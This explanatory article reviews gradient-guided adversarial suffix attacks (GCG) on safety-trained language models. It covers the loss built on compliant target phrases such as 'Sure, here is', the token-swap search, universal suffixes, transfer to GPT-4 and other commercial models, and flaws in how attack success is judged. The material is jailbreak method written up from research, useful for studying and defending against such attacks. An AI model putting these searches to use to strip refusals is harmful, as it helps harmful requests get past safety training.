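# Gradient-Guided Search for Adversarial Suffixes, and What Happens When Part of the Model Has No Gradient

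## Language models, refusals and the search for an input

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, which an attacker adds to the end of a request so that a safety-trained model answers when it would otherwise refuse. Attackers find the string by computer search, and it usually looks like gibberish. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It uses the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, to shortlist tokens to try. Some models contain steps that have no gradient, most notably mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks. Whether such a step makes a model harder to attack depends on how much of the search's success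 comes from the gradient and on what an attacker can use instead.

### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes a text, a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can contain 100,000 tokens. Mueller (2026), in *Words, Morphemes, and Characters*, defines tokens as a model's units of input, usually smaller than words. Common words tend to have their own tokens, while rare words are split into reusable pieces. The textbook chapter *Tokenizers* gives the example of "unforeseen", which splits into "un", "fore" and "seen".

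Mathematically, a token is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Krishna (2026) illustrates this in a lecture with "motel" and "hotel", whose vectors each have a single 1, in different places, and contain no information about the words' similar meanings. The model introduces that information by multiplying the one-hot vector by its embedding matrix, a table with one row per token. The result is the token's row, called its embedding, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers learned in training.

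In the architecture described in Stanford University's *Transformers*, a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks then transforms these vectors, and a last step turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks the next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In an example from a Stanford University course text (2025), the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should be a very likely next token, and once it is added, "Darwin" should be very likely to follow. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

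### Refusals, and a number to push down

Developers first train a model on a very large amount of internet text, which contains a good deal of objectionable material. They then fine-tune it on hand-written examples and human ratings of its answers, so that it stops producing such material on request. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, describe the typical result as a refusal message that begins with an apology and states that the model cannot help. This fine-tuning makes tokens that open a refusal more probable and tokens that open a compliant answer less probable. The probability of a compliant opening does not fall to exactly zero, so an attacker can look for an input that raises it again.

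To automate that, a search needs a loss: a number that is small when the output is close to the wanted one. If the model gives the wanted token a probability of 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. Zou and colleagues define the loss for a suffix as

L(x) = −log p(y | x),

where x is the whole input, suffix included, and y is a short opening in which the model agrees to the request. They target only the opening because many different answers could satisfy the request, and because a model that has begun to comply tends to carry on. The loss is therefore a stand-in. A suffix can bring it very low without any useful harmful content following, and for this reason the success of an attack needs a separate measurement.

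### Why text is harder to search than an image

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each input number. For f(x, y) = x² + 3y at x = 1, y = 1, the gradient is (2, 3), so a tiny increase in y raises f by three times that increase. A function is differentiable where these slopes exist, as they do everywhere for x². Rounding to the nearest whole number has no slope at 2.5, where the result jumps. Just to either side, the slope is zero, which gives a search no direction to move in.

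An image is a grid of brightness values, and it remains a valid image if one of those values changes slightly. An attacker can therefore compute the slope of the loss for every pixel, move all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. Jain and colleagues note that one to five gradient computations can be enough for an attack in computer vision. The first optimisation-based attacks on language models used the same method on models that accept images alongside text.

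Text can't be changed in such small steps. There is no token one per cent of the way from "hotel" to "motel", so an attacker can only swap whole tokens. The model's loss does have a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, because the embedding matrix can multiply a list of fractions as well as a list of zeros and a single 1. But the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a swap is a large change, taking one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The attacker can use the gradient to choose which swaps to try, but has to run the model with the new token in place to find out how a swap changes the loss.

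There are too many possible suffixes to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token suffixes, and about a million ways to change a single token in any one of them. Zou and colleagues note that several earlier attempts at automatic search produced no reliable attack on safety-trained models, and they attribute this to the discreteness of the input. Their own method, GCG, works, but Jain and colleagues estimate that it takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision.

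### What the attacker has access to

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. GCG needs white-box access during the search, but the finished suffix is plain text that the attacker can send to any model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call an attack direct when its target is the model used to build it, and a transfer attack when the target is a different model. Zou and colleagues tried both kinds of attack. They ran their search on open-weight models such as Vicuna, then tested the suffixes on those models and on commercial models whose weights they did not have, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

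The direct case is easier to study and perhaps less worrying in practice. Jain and colleagues point out that someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune the safety training away and then needs no suffix. They regard robustness against a white-box attacker as an aspiration and would rather test defences in a "gray-box" setting, where the weights and parts of the defence stay secret. Work on images normally requires the change to the input to be too small for a person to notice. Jain and colleagues drop this constraint, since nobody inspects a chatbot's inputs by eye, and instead limit the attacker's computation. In their experiments the limit was 513,000 model evaluations, the same as in the original attack.

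### What counts as a success

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which a judge counts it as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. The strings are 3 to 44 tokens long, and the model has to reproduce them exactly, so scoring is trivial. For the instructions, an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry them out. Deciding that may require human judgement.

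Human judgement is slow and expensive, and many later studies use a cheaper rule that goes back to the same paper: search the answer for stock refusal phrases, and count a success if none turns up. This rule tests whether the model declined. It does not test whether the model helped. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a benchmark around that gap. They also had complaints about AdvBench, in which they count 520 instructions, 24 of them asking for the same thing. Their own set, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests in six categories, all of which current models refused when asked directly and all of which have answers that a person can check. A language model reads the whole answer and scores it as

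score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with no content.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for their own judge. Its ranking of attack methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo also correlated negatively (−0.39) with the human ranking. Their explanation is that many attacks that get a model to answer also make the answer worse. They tested 37 attack methods on harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o and on forbidden requests given to a model without safety training. In both tests, the methods that suppressed refusals most tended to lower the quality of the answers.

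The effect is large for GCG itself. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran the attack on 50 AdvBench requests and scored the answers with three judges: a phrase list, a small classifier that others had trained on human preferences, and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives the share of requests on which GCG succeeded according to each judge, with the rate for the same requests without a suffix in brackets.

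| Model | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34% (0%) | 4% (0%) | 18% (0%) |
| Vicuna 7B | 90% (30%) | 36% (4%) | 34% (24%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% (8%) | 24% (0%) | 28% (0%) |

Judged by the phrase list, the attack appears to work almost every time on Vicuna. Under the StrongREJECT criteria, 17 of 50 requests succeed with the suffix and 12 succeed without one. The two judges that score the whole answer also rank the attacks on Vicuna in opposite orders. The trained classifier gives GCG a success rate of 36% and AutoDAN, which finds prompts by genetic search, 4%, while the StrongREJECT criteria give them 34% and 64%. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs or check their judges against human labels, and they claim no statistical significance, so the individual figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

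Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found a similar gap on two small models. The attack success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% when scored with the phrase list and 62.6% when judged by GPT-4o. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. They dropped the phrase list for a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, because its written reasoning rarely contains a stock refusal even when no harmful answer follows.

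A judge that reads the whole answer is an improvement, though a smaller one on attacked outputs than Souly and colleagues' figures would suggest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) draws on 6,642 answers, most of them from attacks such as GCG, that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers agreed in 1,437 cases, about 22% (the paper swaps this percentage with its complement). Four other published judges did, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip. The two sets of results are compatible because the human labels cover only answers that one judge had already flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. However, the flagged answers are the ones counted as successes when an attack's success rate is calculated.

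Errors of this kind would matter less if they affected every model and every attack equally. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when they do not. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Take two models with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one model, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, the reported rates are 60% and 46%. The first model looks clearly less safe, and the whole difference comes from the judge.

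The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which GCG scored 31% and a rival method 89%. GCG was allowed one answer per request, while the rival was allowed 392 and needed only one to succeed. A request that yields a harmful answer in 1% of tries has a 98% chance of yielding at least one in 392 independent tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, unchanged and without any attack, and half of the requests produced at least one success under the StrongREJECT criteria.

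Published success rates for GCG vary widely. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists rates of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7% from five papers, all for AdvBench on Llama 2 7B. It attributes the spread mainly to the randomness of the search, but some of it comes from differences in what the papers counted. The 88% is from Zou and colleagues, who tested a single suffix on the same 25 requests they had used to find it. The same suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 other requests, and when the search produced a separate suffix for each request, the rate on the same model was 56%.

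## How Greedy Coordinate Gradient chooses tokens

GCG starts from a meaningless suffix, such as a single character repeated twenty times, and changes one token per step. In each step, it uses a gradient to estimate how every possible swap would change the loss and shortlists the swaps with the best estimates. It then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist and makes the swap that gave the lowest loss. "Coordinate" refers to the positions in the suffix, and "greedy" means that the search takes the best swap it has tested without considering later steps.

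GCG's search is not specific to harmful requests, and researchers have applied it to other goals by replacing only the loss. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used it to make models answer from a document that contradicts what they learned in training, such as one stating that the BBC develops macOS. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested it in interpretability research, where the aim is to find a text that strongly activates a particular feature inside a model.

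### Why the target is an opening phrase

The loss for a suffix, −log p(y | x), is a sum with one term for each token of the target phrase y:

L(x) = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁).

To compute the loss, the attacker appends the target phrase to the input and runs the model once, which gives the probability of each token given the ones before it. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

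Zou and colleagues use a target phrase of the form "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. A single-token target is simpler and was often enough in earlier attacks on models that accept images. In a text-only attack, however, a suffix could make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for example by asking the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Restating the request in the target makes changing the subject much less useful.

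Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that a model that has begun to comply tends to carry on because safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the versions before that training. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then had the models without safety training continue from "I apologize, but I cannot" in every answer. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, which is close to the rates for the safety-trained versions.

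Qi and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, starting the safety-trained models' answers with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. When they compared the two versions' probabilities at each position of a harmful answer, they found the differences concentrated at the beginning.

Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers train models. The example answers people write for training do not start to help and then refuse. Later in training, developers score the model's own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, training rarely covers what follows a compliant opening. A suffix that makes such an opening likely therefore brings the model to a point that its safety training barely covered. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way, although it cites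 Qi and colleagues for the claim. Some newer models do return to refusing after a compliant opening, which makes the target phrase less reliable against them.

### A slope for every token in the vocabulary

The loss has a slope with respect to each entry of a token's one-hot vector. The attacker computes these slopes with a backward pass, which works from the loss back through the layers to the input. The pass gives one slope for every token in the vocabulary at every position of the suffix.

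Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, derive this number with the chain rule. For a token v at a given position, it is

g(v) = ∇L · e(v),

where e(v) is the token's embedding, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding now at that position, and the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If c is the current token, the estimated effect of replacing it with v is

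g(v) − g(c) = ∇L · (e(v) − e(c)).

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as linear between the current embedding and the new one. Since g(c) is the same for every candidate at a position, ranking the candidates by g(v) alone gives the same order. GCG shortlists the k tokens with the most negative values at each position. It never uses the gradient to compare positions.

According to Cardoso and colleagues, GCG's operative assumption is that the gradient at a token's entry predicts how swapping in that token will change the loss. The prediction can be badly wrong when the embeddings of the old and new tokens are far apart.

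### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings have two numbers instead of a few thousand, that the current token lies at (0, 0), and that the loss at a point (x, y) is

L = −x + 0.5y + 0.4(x² + y²).

At (0, 0) the loss is 0 and the gradient is (−1, 0.5), so the estimated change for a token at (x, y) is −x + 0.5y. The estimate leaves out the last term of the loss, which grows with the square of the distance from (0, 0). The vocabulary contains three other tokens.

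| Token | Embedding | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | −2 | −0.4 |
| B | (1, −1) | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| C | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.75 | −0.55 |

The gradient ranks A first, but A reduces the loss least of the three. With a shortlist of two, GCG computes the exact loss for A and B and chooses B, which gives the lower loss. It never tests C, which also beats A, but this does no harm here because B is the best token available. With a shortlist of one, GCG would have chosen A and achieved only 57% of the possible reduction.

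At the next step, which starts from B, the gradient is (−0.2, −0.3), and the estimated changes in loss for A, the original token and C are −0.5, −0.1 and −0.05. All three estimates are negative, but the swaps would actually raise the loss by 0.3, 0.7 and 0.15. With a shortlist of two, GCG tests A and the original token and moves to A, which raises the loss from −0.7 to −0.4. The algorithm that Zou and colleagues published makes the best swap among those tested even if the current suffix was better, so an attacker has to keep a record of the best suffix found so far.

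If the search could move to any point, it would end at (1.25, −0.625), where the loss is about −0.78. No token lies there, and B is the closest one.

Xu and colleagues criticise GCG for the error it makes with A. The direction of steepest descent from (0, 0) is (1, −0.5), and A is the furthest of the three tokens from that direction, but it gets the best score because the score also rises with distance from (0, 0). Their own method shortlists tokens by direction before considering distance, which would put B and C on the shortlist here. It succeeded on every request they tried on three models, while GCG achieved 98%, 54% and 92%. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the new ranking, because they also changed the loss, and an earlier variant of GCG reached 100% on all three models with the old ranking. However, Xu and colleagues also tested the components separately, and report that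 the new ranking raises the success rate and reduces the number of steps.

### How much of the space a run covers

In the experiments of Zou and colleagues, the suffix has 20 positions and the models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 640,000 possible swaps at each step. A single backward pass estimates the effect of every swap, and a shortlist of 256 tokens per position cuts the number to 5,120. GCG then draws 512 candidates by picking a random position and a random token from that position's shortlist, and runs the model once on each. At each step, it tests fewer than one in a thousand of the possible swaps and makes one of those it tested.

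Over 500 steps, this adds up to 256,000 forward passes, which account for most of the computation, plus 500 passes for the gradients. Jain and colleagues adopted a limit of 513,000 evaluations for testing defences, exactly twice this total, which is what a search against two models at once would need. In 500 steps, the search changes each position 25 times on average, so it can revise earlier choices many times.

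Without the shortlist, testing every swap at a single step would take 640,000 forward passes, two and a half times as many as the whole GCG run. Zou and colleagues found that this exhaustive search usually performs well, but it takes too much compute in most settings. GCG is designed to come close to the same result with far fewer forward passes.

Because the search tests a random sample and each step builds on the one before, two runs on the same request soon diverge and can end with very different suffixes. When Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to activate features, the starting text strongly affected whether the search found a good result. Parallel searches for the same feature often ended at very different losses.

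Ho and colleagues saw much less variation when they repeated their searches with different random seeds. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the share of questions that the model answered from the document changed by 0.02 or less. Each share is an average over about 200 separate searches, so a large difference on a single question would barely change it. The task may also be easier, because the suffix only has to bring out a short answer that the document already contains.

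### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the gradient estimate to attack news classifiers that read text one character at a time. In one example, the classifier labels a story about the hundredth birthday of the Soweto township as world news with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P makes it label the story as science and technology news with 95% confidence.

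To find such a change by brute force, an attacker would have to run the classifier once for every letter of the alphabet at every position in the text. HotFlip instead estimates the effect of every change from one forward and one backward pass, and takes the change with the largest estimate. If one change is not enough, it uses a beam search, which keeps several partly changed texts at a time and extends each of them. It scores a sequence of changes by adding up their estimates, without computing the candidates' exact effects before choosing. These estimates were enough to fool the classifier on more than 90% of the stories when the search could change up to 10% of the characters, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence.

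Swapping whole words was harder. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad" in a film review, the review becomes negative, and a classifier that calls it negative is right. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under these rules, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Someone attacking a chatbot doesn't need these rules, because adding text to a harmful request never makes a harmful answer the right one. Zou and colleagues suspect that nobody had built a reliable attack of this kind earlier partly because researchers were used to preserving the meaning of the text.

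Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the constraint. They looked for a trigger, a short sequence of words that has the same effect on any input, so they averaged the gradient over a batch of examples. They also changed the search to take the few tokens with the best estimates for each position, moving through the trigger from left to right, and score these candidates by their actual loss on the batch. Putting three nonsensical words in front of each positive film review lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues also tried moving the embeddings continuously, but the search with linear estimates converged faster.

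*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) adapted this search to study what models such as BERT and RoBERTa had learned before any task-specific training. These models fill in blanks, so researchers can test them with a sentence that has a gap in it, but the result depends heavily on the wording. AutoPrompt searches for that wording. At each step it takes one position, uses the gradient to shortlist k tokens for it, runs the model with each one in place, and keeps the best. With the prompt it found, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

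AutoPrompt already had the gradient, the shortlist and the exact test. Zou and colleagues credit AutoPrompt with introducing the exact test as an improvement on HotFlip, though the search of Wallace and colleagues had scored candidates by their actual loss a year earlier. AutoPrompt chooses in advance which position to alter and runs all its tests there. GCG's only change is to spread the same number of tests over all positions and make the best swap it finds.

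Testing swaps at several positions in each step could help GCG. Suppose the best available swap would lower the loss by 0.05 at one position and by 0.6 at another. If AutoPrompt is working on the first position, it can gain at most 0.05 in that step, however many tokens it tests. GCG tests some tokens at both positions, so it has a good chance of finding a larger improvement. In the 2023 comparison, both methods shortlisted 256 tokens per position and ran 512 tests per step. Because AutoPrompt works on one position, it can have at most 256 different candidates in a step, so some of GCG's advantage may also come from testing more distinct suffixes.

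### The 2023 comparison

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt and with two methods, PEZ and GBDA, that optimise continuous quantities and then convert them into tokens. All four methods optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps on each of 100 harmful strings and 100 instructions from AdvBench. The table shows the success rates when the search produced separate tokens for each case.

| Method | Vicuna 7B, exact string | Llama 2 7B Chat, exact string | Vicuna 7B, instruction | Llama 2 7B Chat, instruction |
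|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The results for exact strings test the search more cleanly because they don't depend on a judge. GCG's change to AutoPrompt makes a very large difference on this task. The difference is much smaller on instructions, where it nearly disappears for Vicuna. (For GCG on exact strings with Llama 2, the paper's text gives 55% and its table gives 57%.)

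The exact strings are harder to produce because every token has to be right. They average 16 tokens, and if a model gives each token a probability of 95%, the probability of the whole string is only 44%. The difference in average loss on Vicuna's strings, 0.1 for GCG and 0.5 for AutoPrompt, therefore matters a great deal. By contrast, a compliant answer to an instruction can take many forms, so a search that gets only fairly close to its target phrase may still succeed.

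These figures are now mainly of historical interest. GCG's developers ran the comparison and chose the settings for its competitors, and both target models date from 2023. The comparison does show that earlier searches were failing at the optimisation itself, because GCG often found a suffix where they had not, on the same model and with the same number of tokens.

### When the loss is low and the attack fails

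A low loss means that the target phrase is likely, but the average loss per token can be low even when the phrase is unlikely. If the first token of a ten-token phrase has a probability of 5% and the other nine have 99% each, the average loss per token is only 0.31, but the model will start its answer some other way 95% of the time. The later tokens are easy to predict once the first is in place, so they add almost nothing to the loss and bring down the average. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that traced failed attacks to this problem with the first token.

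Their own experiments concern a different failure, in which the phrase appears but no useful answer follows. They ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and labelled all the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. About 90% of the attacks on each model failed. Zou and colleagues found a much lower failure rate for Llama 2, and the stricter definition of success here probably explains much of the difference.

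The four models failed in different ways. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 almost never refused but began with the target phrase and then stopped short or continued with something harmless. Zhu and colleagues reproduce one answer in which the model reads a word in the request in its gardening sense and gives instructions for growing seeds. Xu and colleagues describe a related pattern, in which the model gives the target phrase and then begins a refusal with "However".

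Zhu and colleagues found that attacks with a lower final loss did not succeed more often, which suggests that better optimisation is not the remedy. As the loss fell, there were fewer outright refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. They then skipped the search and wrote the target phrase at the start of the model's answer themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. The outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG.

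This seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' finding that a few compliant tokens are enough to make a safety-trained model give a harmful answer. Part of the difference comes from the models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer ones to recover after the familiar opening. Qi and colleagues had recommended such training, using answers that start out harmful and turn into refusals. The two experiments also supplied different text. Qi and colleagues used the beginning of an actual harmful answer, while the other experiment used "Sure, here is" and a restated request, which contain no harmful content yet and leave the model free to continue in many ways.

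The standard target phrase can also be unnatural for a particular model. Llama 3 tends to open its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". Zhu and colleagues replaced "Sure, here" with "Here" in the target and ran GCG again, which lowered the final loss and raised the success rate. They then chose target phrases for each model that it would readily produce and that led to full answers when supplied directly. On Llama 3, this raised GCG's success rate from 16% to 70% without changing the search. If the newer models had been trained to recover from a compliant opening, that training did not carry over to openings the models had not seen. Zhu and colleagues add that none of the answers contained materially harmful information beyond what is available on the internet.

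Another option is to change what the loss measures. Many studies judge an attack by checking the output for a list of refusal phrases, so an attacker could search for a suffix that makes all of those phrases improbable. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) reports that under such a loss, Llama 2 kept refusing, but in mock-Shakespearean English: "Verily, I say unto thee, it is impossible for me to promote..." The loss was low because none of the listed phrases appeared, but the request remained unanswered. Xu and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their loss rewards the target phrase and penalises refusals that come after it. Once the phrase appears, the loss also penalises whatever harmless continuation the model is producing. This brings the loss closer to the attacker's aim, but it still cannot specify a good answer, because the attacker does not have one to use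 as a target.

Ho and colleagues did not have this difficulty, since they knew the answer they wanted. Their target consists of the answer from the document, a full stop and the marker that ends the model's turn, so an output that matches it ends before the model can retract the answer. With this target, the suffixes changed nearly all the answers on passages written to contradict what the models had learned. But the effect was narrow. A suffix optimised for the question of who develops macOS did not reliably change the answer when the model was asked which country that developer is based in, or when it was asked the same question again later in the conversation. Those answers changed only after Ho and colleagues added the further questions to the loss.

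## Why one suffix can work on many requests and models

A suffix that GCG finds for one request often works on others. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, ran the search 1,200 times on Gemma 2 2B, each time for a single AdvBench request, and tried the resulting suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Researchers call a suffix universal if it works on many requests, including ones not used in the search. An attacker may find one by chance, or can change the search to target universal suffixes directly.

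### One search over many requests

Zou and colleagues changed two steps of GCG to make it search for universal suffixes. To build the shortlist, the search adds up the gradients for several requests and takes the tokens with the best totals. It then tests each candidate suffix on all of those requests and keeps the one with the lowest total loss, where the loss for each request is measured against that request's own target phrase.

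Suppose the gradients predict that token A would change the loss by −2 on one request and by +1.5 on another, while token B would change it by −0.8 and −0.7. A search on the first request alone would prefer A. The totals are −0.5 for A and −1.5 for B, so a search on both requests prefers B. A request with a very steep gradient could outweigh all the others in this sum, so Zou and colleagues clip each gradient to a length of 1 before adding it.

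The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix succeeds on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this works better than starting with all of them. With 25 requests, testing 512 candidates takes 12,800 forward passes per step. A full run can therefore take almost as much compute as 25 separate searches, but the attacker can then reuse the suffix on new requests without searching again.

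The same sums can run over several models. A gradient has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so adding the gradients of two models makes sense only if they share a tokenizer, as Vicuna 7B and 13B do. The finished suffix can still be used on a model with a different tokenizer, which may split it into different tokens.

The suffix that Zou and colleagues found this way for Llama 2 7B worked on 88% of the 25 requests used in the search and 84% of 100 new ones. On Vicuna 7B, the rates were 100% and 98%. The small drop suggests that the search did not overfit to the requests it used, but many requests in AdvBench resemble one another, which makes this test easier than it looks.

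The universal suffix's success rate on Llama 2 was much lower in a later benchmark, HarmBench. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists HarmBench results for 159 requests. Universal suffixes from GCG succeeded on 20.0% of them, and separate suffixes for each request succeeded on 34.5%, whereas Zou and colleagues had found a higher rate for the universal suffix. HarmBench uses different requests and a different judge, and it keeps Llama 2's default system prompt, a standing instruction to be safe. The 84% also comes from a single suffix, so luck in one search could account for part of it. On Qwen 7B, whose system prompt contains little about safety, the universal rate in HarmBench was 73.3%.

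Separate searches can also be a better use of an attacker's computation than summing over requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared one search over ten requests with ten separate searches that took the same total computation, three times on each of three models. On Gemma 2 2B, the joint search gave the most universal suffix every time. At least one of the ten separate suffixes was more universal than the joint one in two of the three comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B and in all three on Qwen2.5 1.5B.

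### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

For their tests on commercial models, Zou and colleagues ran the search twice on Vicuna 7B and 13B together, and once on those two models plus Guanaco 7B and 13B. They then tested the three suffixes on 388 requests that the searches had not used. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
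|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes in a row | 79.6% | 24.2% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the above suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts a request as a success if at least one of four attempts works. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. No single suffix exceeded a 34.5% success rate on GPT-4. Joining the three suffixes together raised the success rate a great deal on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the longer input and returned a request for clarification.

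Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which would make Vicuna a partial copy of ChatGPT. The near-total failure on Claude 2 fits this explanation, but it could equally come from better safety training or from filters around the model. Results on the older Claude 1 complicate the explanation further, since the Vicuna suffixes succeeded on at most 2.6% of requests, while the suffix that also drew on Guanaco succeeded on 37.6%.

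During the search on four models, the loss fell steeply in the first half and then levelled off. Transfer to commercial models rose in the first half and declined in the second. This is a sign that later swaps overfit to details of the source models that other models don't share. An attacker can't detect the decline from the loss, and would have to test intermediate suffixes on the target to know when to stop. Zou and colleagues took the suffix with the lowest loss from each 500-step run, and an earlier one might have transferred better.

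### Later tests of transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) optimised suffixes on the same groups of source models and tested them on 13 open models. They measured how much a suffix raised the success rate above the rate without one, using the Llama Guard classifier as the judge. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Some open models were also vulnerable, but the average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and a version of Starling 7B.

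All three resistant models had undergone preference training, in which developers adjust a model using comparisons between answers. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack. Optimising suffixes directly on the preference-trained models did not overcome their resistance. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average, and suffixes did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

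Meade and colleagues tested whether imitation passes on this resistance. They took Llama 2 7B without its safety training and fine-tuned it on answers written by the safety-trained version. On five sets of harmful requests without a suffix, the copy gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time and the safety-trained model never did. Yet GCG reached a high success rate on the copy within the first few steps, while on the safety-trained model it progressed slowly and often failed. The copy had learned to refuse harmful requests but not to keep refusing under attack, a difference that an ordinary safety test would have missed. On models trained by imitation, suffixes also generalised well to new requests, including those on topics the search had not covered.

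But preference training doesn't always protect a model. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, report that universal suffixes optimised on another version of Starling succeeded on 81.2% of HarmBench's test requests. That figure includes any requests the model would have answered without a suffix. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and some searches on preference-trained models had produced nothing by then, so longer searches might have narrowed the gap.

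A suffix that fails on a new model can still be a useful starting point for a search on that model. Liu and colleagues first optimised a suffix on one model for only the first token of the target phrase, then continued on a second model with the full phrase. With Mistral as the first model and Llama 2 as the second, the success rate was 28.9%, compared with 19.5% for an ordinary search with the same total number of steps. When both stages ran on Llama 2, the rate was 39.0%, which means that much of what the first stage finds is specific to the model.

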